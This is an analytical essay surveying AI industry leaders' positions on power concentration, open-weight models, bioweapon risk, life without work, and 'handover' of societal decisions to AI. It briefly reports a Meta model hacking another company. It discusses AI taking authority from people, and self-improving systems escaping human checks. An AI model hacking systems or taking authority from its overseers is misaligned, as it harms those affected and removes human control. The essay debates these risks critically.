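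Ranking the actors separately makes it easy to miss the danger of an alliance between them. An alliance would combine a company's skill in using the best models with a government's army, and neither has both alone. Amodei's company, Anthropic, was already working with the US government when the essay came out. Critics pointed to its $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, a data company that helps the US immigration agency track migrants.

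The blogger thezvi argues in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei's list has the wrong emphasis. If AI systems took part in the economy on the scale Amodei describes, they would control a growing share of its resources themselves, so thezvi thinks people should worry less about which humans get rich. Who owns company shares would hardly matter if people could not keep authority over AI systems.

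### The founders' pledge

Amodei wants the people at the forefront of the AI boom to give away "both their wealth and their power". He and Anthropic's six other founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Fortune (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that each founder has about $3.7 billion, which makes the pledge worth about $21 billion. In January 2026 investors were discussing nearly doubling Anthropic's valuation, which would raise the pledge to about $40 billion. Employees have also promised to donate shares that could be worth billions, and the company says it will match their donations.

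Many rich people in technology think philanthropy is always fraudulent or useless, an attitude Amodei calls "cynical and nihilistic" (quoted in NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth*). The founders' pledge to give away 80% of their wealth is a serious reply, and if they keep it, it will be one of the largest gifts in history. But it's small next to the problem he describes. Angelo cites an estimate that US tech billionaires gained $550 billion in 2025, so even a $40 billion gift would be about 7% of one year's gains.

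The pledge would also reduce the founders' wealth much more than their power. A founder who gives away 80% of $100 billion still has $20 billion, and usually chooses which causes receive the other $80 billion. A donation also doesn't change who decides which models Anthropic releases. The founders set the company up as a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a social purpose against profit but leaves the decision to them.

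### Zuckerberg's balance of power

Zuckerberg would deal with concentrated power by giving everyone the same tool. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a short letter published by Meta in July 2025, he objected to people in the industry who want to automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity to live "on a dole of its output". He went further in a Wall Street Journal op-ed of July 28, *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (Zuckerberg, 2026), calling wide access the basis of safety. Two weeks later he expanded it to about 6,500 words in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*.

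He thinks a single benevolent superintelligence is impossible because people want different things, and an AI that ruled on everyone's behalf would have to favor some values over others. He argues that people should instead have their own AI agents, which would compete and keep each other in check. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he says, that person would win cases they deserve to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today, when the richer side can often afford better representation.

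PPC Land, an advertising trade publication, objects that the example leaves out the most likely outcome, in which everyone has an AI lawyer but some people can afford far more of its time. Meta plans to offer free versions and to auction extra computing power. A tenant might get an hour of free AI work on her case while her landlord's company buys a thousand hours. In a simple dispute over a deposit, the extra hours would add little, and Zuckerberg would be right. In a complicated case where more searching keeps finding better arguments, the landlord would win because of money, much as happens now. An auction gives computing power to whoever will pay most, so people with more money would get more control over AI.

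Zuckerberg describes how an even bigger imbalance could arise. A self-improving AI might find ways to get 100 times as much intelligence from each unit of electricity. A lab with 1% of the world's computing power would then have about as much effective intelligence as everyone else combined. He proposes that companies spend enough on self-improvement to keep up and devote the large majority of their computing power to people's own goals.

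People could hold most of the world's computing power and still lose the upper hand to self-improving AI. If 10% of that computing power runs self-improving systems that are 100 times as efficient as the rest, those systems have about 92% of the effective intelligence. People keep the upper hand only if their own agents get the improvements almost immediately. This supports Zuckerberg's claim that the most dangerous thing a lab could do is train powerful models and keep them for itself. But it also means that the balance of power he describes depends on labs releasing their best work quickly, including work that might be dangerous.

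Amodei doubts that AI systems would check each other reliably. Developers use similar training methods, and many systems may be copies of a few base models, so they could fail in the same way at the same time. Thezvi adds that human rivals stay roughly in balance partly because nobody can be in two places at once, while an AI can run on as many computers as its owner has. Anthony Aguirre, head of the AI safety nonprofit Future of Life Institute, asked in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) why Meta thinks anyone could control something so much more capable than people. In a recent example of the problem, a Meta model hacked another company days before Zuckerberg's letter came out, according to *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026).

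### Altman and the ring

Altman shares some of both men's worries. In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, he wrote that AI could easily upset the balance of power between capital and labor and that governments might have to intervene early. He has also compared the urge to be the one who controls AGI to the "ring of power" in Tolkien's novels, which corrupts whoever holds it. He proposes sharing the technology widely so that nobody has sole control of it.

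The ring metaphor fits control over AI better than wealth, because a person can give up shares in OpenAI and still want to decide what its models do. It also applies to the power to stop AI development in an emergency, which may not be safe in anyone's hands, including the government's. Altman wants the government to have that power so that democratic processes decide, rather than a single company, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*.

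### The dispute over open weights

These disagreements became a policy dispute in July 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, a model about as capable as the best American ones. It was open-weight, meaning that anyone could download its trained parameters, change them and run the model. Some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models. On July 24, Jensen Huang of Nvidia used his first post on X to promote a letter from 25 companies and groups urging Washington not to restrict open models. By August 3, more than 270 organizations had signed it. The text is in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

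The signatories argue that open models let startups, hospitals and universities use advanced AI without depending on one supplier, which keeps prices down and spreads the gains. They accept that nobody can recall a model after its release. But they say that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable tools, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Outsiders can also examine an open model for faults.

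Amodei replied on July 27 in a statement on the website of Anthropic, which hadn't signed. He called open models a "public good" as long as they don't have dangerous capabilities. He opposed banning them, arguing that criminals and terrorists, who are unlikely to run legitimate American businesses, would ignore a ban. He instead proposed keeping advanced chips out of China, stopping industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a rival's model), and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

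Amodei said he agreed with much of the letter, though news coverage presented the dispute as a fight over whether to allow open models. He rejects its claims that open models necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely and wants each model tested to find out.

Both sides pay too little attention to computing power. Models may be free to download, but they aren't free to run. Someone with one powerful computer can run a few copies, while a large company can run millions. Downloading a model does give people real independence, because the developer can't raise the price, read their conversations or cut off access. But it doesn't give them anything like the company's power. A few copies may be enough to run a small business or help with a single terrible crime, but they can't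 counterbalance a country of geniuses in a data center. Wide release may therefore spread the ability to do harm more evenly than it spreads power.

### A model that could help make a bioweapon

Zuckerberg urges humility about the risk that a developer's new model could guide someone without much training through making a virus that could start a pandemic. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so. He would put more effort into controlling physical materials and speeding up the approval of new treatments, and would change strategy if harmful examples began to emerge.

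Waiting for examples of harm is a poor plan here. If a million people download the model, five of them want to cause a pandemic, and each has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 41%. Even if the other 999,995 people are using the model to cure diseases, that helps only if the cure arrives in time. The first example of harm might be the pandemic itself, and by then nobody could withdraw the model.

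Amodei says that defending against such a virus would take years even in the best case, and cites Operation Warp Speed, the US program to develop COVID vaccines. His point holds up even though regulators approved the mRNA vaccines in nine months, an example he gives earlier, because making and delivering billions of doses takes much longer than approving a vaccine.

Zuckerberg's case for wide access is much stronger in cybersecurity than in biology, because a defender who finds a software flaw can often send a fix to millions of machines within days. He points out that Hugging Face used open models to patch weaknesses after its break-in. However, hospitals and power companies often run old systems that nobody updates promptly.

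A closed model isn't completely safe either, because thieves may steal it and users sometimes get around its restrictions. But its developer can watch for suspicious requests, fix a weakness or shut the model down. These advantages are a good reason not to release the weights of a model that really could help cause a pandemic. The American tests Amodei proposes can't stop a Chinese company from releasing such a model. He accepts that testing would have to be global and thinks China might cooperate, since a pandemic would threaten it as well.

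### A state that controls all access

Suppose a government requires a license for every use of advanced AI, reads the records and keeps the most capable model for itself. After a disputed election, it cuts off access for newspapers and opposition parties. Open models would help here, because a newspaper with a copy on its own computers could go on searching leaked documents. Officials couldn't switch that copy off remotely and would have to find and seize the computers.

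That is a valuable protection, but the government would still have far more computing power than the newspaper, as well as the police and any automated weapons. Amodei stresses that the most dangerous model may be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. Open releases elsewhere would not reduce that danger. A government can also support openness without wanting its own citizens to be free. Fortune (2026) points out that Xi Jinping has been promoting openness in much the same language as Huang's letter.

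Zuckerberg's plan has a weakness in this case. He wants labs to give the government unfinished versions of new models before the public gets them, along with engineers to help use them. This is meant to help fix security flaws early, but it would also give the government a head start on every new capability. He says that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable" when companies or countries compete. It would be just as valuable to a government that wanted to spy on its critics. He also promises a private mode in which even Meta can't read what people tell their agents. That would protect users' secrets, but Meta could still have to shut the service down if a government ordered it to.

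Amodei's remedies mostly address foreign autocracies. Anthropic argues for export controls in its scenarios for 2028, saying that American chips could otherwise help authoritarian governments automate repression. At home, Amodei wants courts and legislatures to oversee autonomous weapons. He recognizes that the power to block dangerous models could become a way of controlling access, so he would limit it to a few specific dangers and add protections against political favoritism.

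The two cases involve different capabilities, so a society could release models that help journalists and small businesses and hold back those that can help make a pandemic virus. In 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it made open. His remaining disagreement with Amodei is largely about timing. Amodei would test a model for dangerous biology before release, while Zuckerberg would react to evidence of harm. Amodei has the better argument on biology, but neither man has a convincing way to stop a domestic government from abusing the advantage it would gain from early access or control.

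### Whose business each remedy suits

Every one of these leaders recommends something that would help his own company.

| Leader | What he wants | How it could help his company | What it could cost his company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei | Safety tests, chip controls, action against distillation | Slows Chinese competitors and makes Claude harder to copy | Anthropic's own models could fail the tests |
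| Zuckerberg | Wide access, open models, freedom to distill | Brings in users and lets Meta learn from rivals' models | Free use takes a lot of computing power |
| Huang | Open models | More organizations buy chips to run them | Very little |
| Altman | Open models and an emergency brake in government hands | A brake would stop competitors too | The government could stop OpenAI |

Critics quoted in The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) suspect that the labs' warnings are a calculated way to attract investors. Amodei answered a similar charge in February by saying that calling his own models dangerous isn't an effective marketing strategy. That may be true for some customers, but investors can also take a warning that a product could transform the world as a sign that it is powerful. His better defense is that he opposes a ban on open models, even though a ban would protect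 American AI companies from cheap competition. But two of his three measures would still hold back Chinese competitors, so Anthropic would give up less protection than that defense suggests.

The open letter is a good test of how much self-interest explains companies' positions on open-weight AI. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* noted that the three biggest companies that hadn't signed, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sold closed models and would gain most from a crackdown. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported. Their commercial interests hadn't changed in two days, so self-interest was at best an incomplete explanation. But signing required almost nothing of them, because the letter doesn't commit anyone to release a model.

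PPC Land searched Zuckerberg's long letter and found no mention of advertising, which brought Meta $59.36 billion in a single quarter of 2026 and pays for the computers he describes. An agent that knows someone's goals, health and finances would be very useful to an advertising company. The private mode could prevent Meta from using that information, but only in conversations where people turn it on. This doesn't refute his argument about concentrated power, but it gives people a reason to ask who an agent would be working for when the best choice for its user isn't the best one for Meta.

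UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* makes a broader complaint, that Amodei treats the commercial race as outside anyone's control when leaders like him choose to take part in it. Amodei's answer is that AI is such a "glittering prize" that others would go ahead anyway. That is a plausible reason for one company not to stop on its own, but every company in the race can give the same reason.

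A leader could answer these suspicions best by accepting limits on his own authority. Zuckerberg has given Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for new models and to review whether each release meets them. He says he shouldn't be the only person who decides. But he controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who withhold approval.

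## What people would do if work became optional

A job gives people pay, status, a daily structure, company and the sense that somebody needs them. A government can replace the pay by sending checks, but it's much less clear what would replace the rest. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent US poll in which 67% of respondents said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity.

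None of the leaders has discussed these benefits one by one, so the table summarizes scattered remarks. It includes remarks by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who is now OpenAI's head of strategic futures.

| | Income | Status | Structure and company | Being useful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei | Needs a new system | Can come from hard personal projects | Survive through relationships and projects | Matters less than people fear |
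| Altman | New jobs and a share of what AI creates | Survives in new jobs | Survive in new jobs | Survives, because people care about people |
| Musk | Federal checks | Little said | Available to anyone who works by choice | In doubt |
| Hassabis | Needs new economic models | Could come from art or sport | Little said | A question for philosophers |
| Ball | Depends on who holds power | Human staff may become a status symbol | Human company may become a luxury | Survives where people want a person |

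### Why the leaders think meaning could survive

Amodei ends *Machines of Loving Grace* with a section on work and meaning, and expects meaning to be an easier problem than income. In a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (Reece, 2024), he calls it a mistake to think a task is meaningless "simply because an AI could do them better". He argues that most people aren't the best in the world at anything, and that it doesn't bother them much. He enjoys video games and cycling up mountains, although other people are far better at both. He thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships, and that people who want achievement could still spend years on a difficult, unpaid project.

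Comparing people outperformed by AI with people today who aren't the best at what they do overlooks a difference in capacity. The world's best surgeon can operate on only a few patients, so the world needs thousands of other surgeons, but an AI running in millions of copies wouldn't have that limit. Amodei concedes that people today can contribute without being the best, but replies that they also enjoy plenty of things with no economic value. That is true, but most do so as part of a life in which other people also rely on them.

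He adds that hunter-gatherers might have thought life would be meaningless without hunting. The philosopher Harvey Lederman quotes this remark in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* but still feels dread about once a week at the thought that everyone will lose their job. The history of hunting is only mildly reassuring, because people who gave it up took up farming, which their families needed just as much. It shows that people can exchange one necessary activity for another, but not that they can do without any.

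In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman similarly imagines a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago who would think many of today's jobs were fake. He hopes future jobs will look just as fake to us but feel important to the people doing them. He also thinks people have a lasting advantage over machines because they care about each other. His hope about jobs depends on that advantage. The farmer might find a video game designer's job silly, but customers pay for the games. Once a machine can make better games for almost nothing, the designer keeps the job only if customers care that a person made them.

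At the investment forum in November 2025, Musk compared future work to a hobby, like growing vegetables in the backyard when the store sells them. Gardening shows that people will work hard at something unnecessary, but nobody goes hungry if a gardener gives up. At a technology conference in Paris in 2024, Musk himself questioned whether life would have meaning if machines could do everything better, and suggested that people's role might be to give meaning to AI.

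Hassabis treats what people would do without needing to work as an open question. At Davos in January 2026, he mentioned art and extreme sports as things people already do without an economic reason. But in his July essay, he asks what "meaning and purpose" will be in a world without scarcity (quoted in Reece, 2026). He has also called for great new philosophers. The blog essay *AGI - We Need Philosophy* defends this call, arguing that better models can't tell people what a good life is.

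Hassabis, Legg and the Google executive James Manyika wrote the essay that introduces the DeepMind Institute, which is meant to bring together different disciplines to study such questions. The Cambridge philosopher Stephen Cave, one of the institute's first contributors, argues in *Principles for a New Utopianism* (2026) that avoiding catastrophe isn't enough and that societies must decide which changes they want from AGI. With the turmoil of the twentieth century in mind, he proposes a pragmatic utopianism that combines hope with humility.

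Teslo's *Curing cancer won't redeem AI* (2026) argues that people's fears about AI are really about losing agency and purpose, which medical breakthroughs won't fix. In a talk at Google DeepMind, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *My talk at DeepMind* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen predicted instead that people would be exhausted by having too much meaning in their lives. He expects more leisure rather than mass unemployment, and says that AI has made him busier. But Cowen is a professor and writer who can largely choose what to work on, unlike a payroll clerk whose employer no longer needs her.

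### A researcher and a carer

A biologist might spend three years working out how a parasite evades the immune system, even though an AI could have found the answer in an afternoon. Amodei's argument applies to much of what she gets from the work: a hard problem, a reason to go to the laboratory, colleagues to argue with and, at the end, an understanding of the parasite. Chess is an encouraging precedent, because people still play it and admire its champions decades after computers became better than the best players.

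But the biologist, unlike a chess player, is trying to tell the world something it doesn't know. If an AI has already published the answer, she is studying rather than discovering. If nobody has asked an AI, she finds the answer first only because everyone else has agreed not to ask one. When the parasite makes people ill, everyone else shouldn't agree to that, because patients would wait three years for an answer they could have had the same day.

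The more a researcher's result matters to other people, the harder it is to justify letting her find it slowly. So research could survive as a hobby mainly where nobody is waiting for the results, which is the kind least likely to make her feel useful. She may still help decide which questions are worth asking, since that depends partly on what people want to know.

A carer who helps an elderly man wash, dress and eat is in a stronger position than a parasite researcher, whose discoveries would be the same whoever made them. A robot could do all of the carer's work equally well, but the man wants a person there, so a better robot won't replace her unless he changes his mind.

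He might, of course, and people who grow up with robots may not share his preference in the first place.

He also has to be able to pay. Twenty hours of care a week at $30 an hour costs $31,200 a year, more than twice a basic income of $12,000. A robot at $2 an hour would cost about $2,100 a year. Ball described this sort of future to Berruezo (2026) in *Dean Ball (OpenAI): "We should not think about AI as a race"*, saying that dealing with another person might become a luxury. He said that having more people around you might even become a status symbol "because they're very expensive".

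Human labor would be expensive only if people could afford to turn the work down. If most other jobs disappeared and millions of people competed to be carers, the wage might fall to $8 an hour. The same care would then cost about $8,300 a year, and the carer would be poor. Wealthy Victorian households had many servants because labor was cheap. A generous basic income would push wages back up by letting carers refuse bad jobs, but fewer clients could then afford human care. In Ball's example, the status also belongs to the employer, and someone hired mainly to show how rich another person is may not feel very useful.

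Ball says this depends on human preferences still mattering in the economy. If the old man has no money, his wish for a human carer has no effect on the market. Ball therefore thinks the main thing to avoid is a concentration of political and economic power, and he would also forbid AI systems from owning property.

### How people without jobs feel

Chan and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind but don't speak for it, reviewed studies of several groups who already live without ordinary jobs or could afford to. They chose the studies by judgment, without trying to cover everything, and gave priority to research that can separate cause from effect, such as studies of mass layoffs.

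Losing a job can do serious harm even where the state provides generous support. After plant closures in Denmark, the risk of death among workers who lost their jobs was 79% higher in the first year and still 11% higher 20 years later. Unemployment also harms mental health and life satisfaction more than the loss of income can explain.

Some research finds that unemployed people feel about as good day to day, on average, as people with jobs, because many people don't enjoy working and the unemployed have more time for leisure. Yet they're much less satisfied with their lives as a whole. People in Musk's world of hobbies could likewise enjoy most of their days and still feel that their lives were going badly.

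Psychologists disagree about which part of a job matters most. Marie Jahoda thought unemployed people suffer mainly because they lose the structure, social contact, status, regular activity and shared purpose that jobs provide as a side effect. David Fryer blamed money trouble, which stops people from planning their future. A study of unemployed Australians partly supports both. Financial strain predicted their wellbeing best, but status, structure and shared purpose also mattered. Social contact didn't make a significant difference, and European surveys show that unemployed people don't necessarily see less of their friends.

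Amodei thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships. Unemployed people seem to keep their relationships more easily than anything else, yet they still do badly. Poverty is part of the reason, so the evidence doesn't refute him, but it suggests that friends and family can't make up for everything else a job provides.

In several American and Swedish studies, 85% to 89% of lottery winners kept working. The Swedish result is weaker evidence of what people would do if work were optional, because the average prize was just under $400,000, which would provide only about $16,000 a year at a 4% return. In one of the American studies, however, the winners who kept working had won $5.2 million on average, enough for about $208,000 a year. A few huge jackpots could have raised that average, but many of these winners could probably have stopped working for good. Swedish winners often used the money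 to take unpaid leave or work shorter hours. Recipients in the cash trial that Altman helped fund also cut their hours, but only slightly.

Retirement is the best evidence that people can be happy without a job. More than 90% of American retirees say they're satisfied. In one study that followed people through retirement, about 70% felt much the same throughout, 25% felt worse and then recovered, and 5% steadily improved. The study included only people who lived at least about eight years after retiring, so its results may be too positive. Retiring early seems to cause some mental decline. On average, retirees lose a little of their sense of purpose, but people who leave exhausting jobs with little freedom often gain some.

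These good results apply mainly to people who chose to retire. Between 20% and 30% of retirees say that illness, layoffs or family duties forced them out, and they do much worse. Choice also matters for mothers. In one study, mothers at home who wanted a job were worse off than mothers who had a job and would rather have been at home. This distinction is important for Musk's claim that work will be "optional", because work is optional only for people who could get a job if they wanted one.

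Other people's expectations matter too. When unemployed Germans reach retirement age, they become more satisfied with their lives. Their income and daily routine hardly change, but they are no longer expected to have a job. British researchers found that unemployment does less psychological harm to people whose partners or neighbors are also out of work. If nobody had a job, much of the shame might disappear. Physical health may not follow the same pattern, since the Danish researchers found that job loss raised mortality more where local unemployment was high.

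### When nobody is needed

All of these people live in societies that still need workers. The unemployed are usually short of money and surrounded by people with jobs, so they may be worse off than people in a rich society where nobody works. Lottery winners can go back to an employer who needs them. After AGI, they might want to work just as much but find nothing useful to do. Retirees can feel that they have earned their rest after decades of work, but a 25-year-old who has never had a job can't.

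Volunteering helps many retirees, and some studies find benefits from as little as an hour a week, especially when the volunteers feel appreciated. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend offering people a choice of volunteering, civic roles and government jobs, and consider a basic income insufficient by itself. But an AI that can do every paid job can also run a food bank. Much volunteering would then be unnecessary, like the biologist's research. The volunteering most likely to survive is work that people want a human to do, such as visiting someone who is lonely.

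Citizens of the Gulf states may be the closest match to people whose work is optional, because oil paid for much of their way of life. In 2001, most Gulf governments employed more than 60% of working citizens, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90%. The jobs were secure and well paid, with light workloads. Public employees in Arab countries say they are happier than private-sector employees, which suggests that a job can provide status and structure even if the economy could manage without it, although high pay probably explains part of their happiness. The match is imperfect because these countries depended on millions of foreign workers.

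Susskind (2023) considers in *Work and meaning in the age of AI* whether governments should only replace lost income or also protect jobs for the meaning they provide. The Civilian Conservation Corps, which employed young American men during the Great Depression, is a good argument for providing work. Its members lived about a year longer as a result and earned 4.6% more over their lifetimes. But the country wanted the trees they planted and the parks they built, and had no machines to do that work. People whom a government kept in jobs after AGI would know that a machine could do their work better.

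Leisure may not be enough either. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes worried that people had learned "to strive and not to enjoy". The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Work, Play, Reality* considers whether friendship, art and games could make up for lost achievement. It also warns that a basic income might not last in a democracy where many people have lost their skills and status.

The Gulf states show how people who live on state support can lose influence as well as purpose. After oil prices crashed in 2014, governments cut subsidies on necessities and often responded with repression when people protested. *My last three years of work*, an essay by an Anthropic employee, lists political stability among the things work provides to society.

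The studies of unemployment are a better guide to the transition than to a world where nobody works. AI will probably take some jobs long before it takes all of them, and Chan and colleagues expect the belief that adults should work to persist as long as many people still have jobs. A paralegal who loses her job to AI in 2030 will still have neighbors who leave for the office every morning. She may be less likely to find similar work than someone laid off in an ordinary recession, and unemployment tends to do more psychological harm the longer it lasts.

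## Which decisions should pass from people to AI

Even if machines did all the work, people could still decide how to run their society. In November 2026 the leaders argued in public about whether people should keep making those decisions once AI is better at it. They often talked past each other, because "handing decisions to AI" can mean anything from letting a taxi drive itself to letting machines govern.

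### From one task to a whole city

Take a city that uses AI in its ambulance service and gradually gives it more to do.

| | What the AI does | What people can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automating a task | Plans the route for each ambulance | Ignore the route, change the rules or go back to maps |
| Relying on AI in safety-critical choices | Decides which ambulance goes to which emergency, and dispatchers may not overrule it | Review the results and end the arrangement |
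| Letting AI govern | Decides how much the city spends on ambulances and schools, and who pays | Take the power back, if the law still allows it |
| A transfer nobody can reverse | Any of these | Nothing that would change who decides |

A city can check whether an AI dispatches ambulances better than its human dispatchers, because nearly everyone wants ambulances to save as many lives as possible. But people disagree about what a city budget is for. A retired couple may want more ambulances and a young family better schools, and no test can show which of them is right.

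Whether people can reverse a transfer is a separate question. The council could let an AI set the budget for one year and then take the power back. But a city that has let AI plan its routes for 30 years may have nobody left who can run the service without it, even though no one gave the AI authority.

In this debate, "handover" means transferring authority over society's direction from people to AI systems. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a version in which an AI directs civilization and people live comfortably under its care. She found this version alarmingly common among people in San Francisco who want humanity to survive. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, lists five versions, including "Night Watchman", "President Claude" and "God". Teslo thinks the blogger Scott Alexander prefers "God", in which people let an AI arrange the world as it sees fit once they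 are satisfied that it is fully on their side.

### The dispute of November 2026

Early in the month, Altman said that curing cancer in exchange for people's control over the future was "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). At the DealBook Summit, a New York Times event, he called a gradual handover of control to AI a "terrible idea", as Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. On November 22, Alexandr Wang of Meta reacted to a mathematical breakthrough at Anthropic that made superintelligence seem close, posting on X that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Neither man named Anthropic as the company he had in mind.

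Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing unnamed people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions, that some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also described a slide from several years ago, made public in a lawsuit, with Anthropic's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

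Mills then listed things Amodei had said himself:

- In February 2026, in an interview with The New York Times, he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, although society would need time to adapt.
- The same month he told CBS that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be "needed for the defense of democracy" if adversaries deployed them first.
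- In November 2024 he predicted that AI systems would run research projects and that "they'll be ordering humans" or other AI systems around.
- In *Machines of Loving Grace* he described an economy that distributes resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans".

She also reported his view that there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions than AI would.

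Amodei replied on X that day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", but his view of letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a whole piece of software, was "mixed", as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. He thought more automation was clearly desirable in many cases and would save a lot of lives, but he would slow or stop some of it to give people time to adapt to job losses.

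He also accused unnamed chief executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) quotes his complaint that they repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". An Axios spokesperson told Castro that the outlet stood by its reporting. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft sided with Amodei against the slogans.

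### How far the denial goes

The phrase Amodei rejected, "surrendering human free will," came from Axios. Nobody had quoted him as saying it, and few people would defend it. His distinction between governing and doing tasks is more informative because it can be compared with his earlier remarks.

His prediction about research fits the distinction well. A student who takes orders from an AI in a laboratory can quit, and the laboratory still has to obey laws that people make. His remark about life-critical cases also fits, if he was thinking of cars and operating rooms. But pandemic policy, policing and nuclear weapons are life-critical too, and he hasn't said who would decide which cases count. Weapons are harder to classify. If an elected government chose to deploy them, the AI wouldn't be governing, but a machine that decides whom to kill would still be using the state's most serious power.

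The remark about resources doesn't fit at all. AI systems that decided what to reward in people would in effect be governing them, even if their judgments were "derived from human values", as Amodei added. However, the essay presents this as one of several possible economies, all of which he said had plenty of problems. The passage shows that he was willing to consider the idea in 2024, but not that he wanted it to happen. The Straits Times noted that his reply didn't address his earlier remarks. He could have removed most of the doubt by saying that he no longer considers that economy acceptable.

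Outside observers disagree about whether to believe Amodei. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found that the reply matched Amodei's other public statements. The closest thing he found to an endorsement of handover was the "god in a box" slide, which he dates to 2023 and doubts the company fully approved. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit.

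Amodei can speak with authority only about his own views, not his employees'. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, has also rejected handover. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of people who work on AI safety support it, and that support is even more common inside the AI companies. Nobody has published a proper survey, and Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when her essay came out, so her estimate is a newcomer's impression. But it is broadly consistent with what Axios' sources said.

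The complaint about slogans is mostly fair. OpenAI and Meta also sell agents that complete longer and longer tasks with less supervision. Yet Anthropic does the same. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026), a Chinese news report based on TechCrunch's, reports Amodei saying that every company releases models that can automate more work and claims to understand the risks. By that standard, his words about self-determination don't distinguish his products from his rivals'.

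### The case for letting AI decide

According to Mills, Amodei and others argue that once AI has proved better than people at curing diseases or preventing disasters, it would be irrational, and perhaps even wrong, to keep those decisions in human hands. Supporters of this argument point to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

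The argument has several steps, and someone can accept the early ones without the later ones:

1. AI makes some kinds of decisions better than people do, and the results prove it.
2. When lives depend on a decision, people should use whichever method saves the most.
3. People who can overrule the AI will make the results worse.
4. So for these decisions, AI should have the final say.
5. As AI improves, the same will be true of more and more decisions, eventually including how to run an economy or a country.
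6. So people should eventually let AI govern.

The third step is stronger than it may seem. Suppose the ambulance service handles 1,000 emergencies, and each requires a choice between two ambulances. The AI would choose the worse one 10 times, and a good dispatcher would do so 100 times. If their mistakes are unrelated, they would disagree in 108 cases, and the AI would be right in 99 of them. A dispatcher who overruled the AI every time they disagreed would correct 9 mistakes and introduce 99 new ones.

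But a sensible dispatcher might overrule the AI only when she knows something it doesn't, for instance that a bridge has just closed. If she is right in more than half of those cases, the service does better with her. The third step is therefore true only when people can't tell which of their disagreements with the AI to trust. That may happen eventually, since chess players already gain little by second-guessing a modern chess program. But chess programs have all the relevant information.

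The argument fails at the fifth step. The first four steps rely on an agreed measure of success, such as deaths avoided. A country has no such measure, because its citizens' disagreements are partly about what success would be. A better forecaster could help them a great deal by predicting what a tax would do to wages and prices, but they would still have to decide who should pay it.

Amodei seems to agree. According to 凤凰网, he said that the argument against autocracy applies word for word to government by AI. A wise dictator might also make faster and better decisions than a parliament, but most people in democracies don't think that's a good reason to have a dictator. He can therefore consistently support AI surgeons and oppose AI rulers.

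### Who would have agreed to it

Teslo asks when most of humanity would have consented to handing power to AI, and what democracy would mean afterwards. Supporters of a handover could reply that people can consent to give power away. Voters already accept that independent central banks set interest rates, because politicians are tempted to cut rates before elections. A parliament could give an AI a similar job.

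Parliaments limit the power they give central banks, though. They set the bank's goal by law, appoint its governors for fixed terms and can change the law. An AI that worked under the same conditions would be a powerful civil servant, and people would still have authority over society. They would lose that authority if the AI chose its own goals or no parliament could dismiss it. One generation can't consent to that on behalf of people who haven't been born and who would have no way to withdraw.

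Garrison Lovely, a journalist, thinks the lack of consent starts much earlier. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026), he argues that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such a technology, and that Amodei and his competitors have already made that choice for everyone. He points to an exercise in which Anthropic and a nonprofit invited around 1,000 Americans to suggest rules for Claude. Participants could influence how the model behaved, but Anthropic decided whether to use their suggestions.

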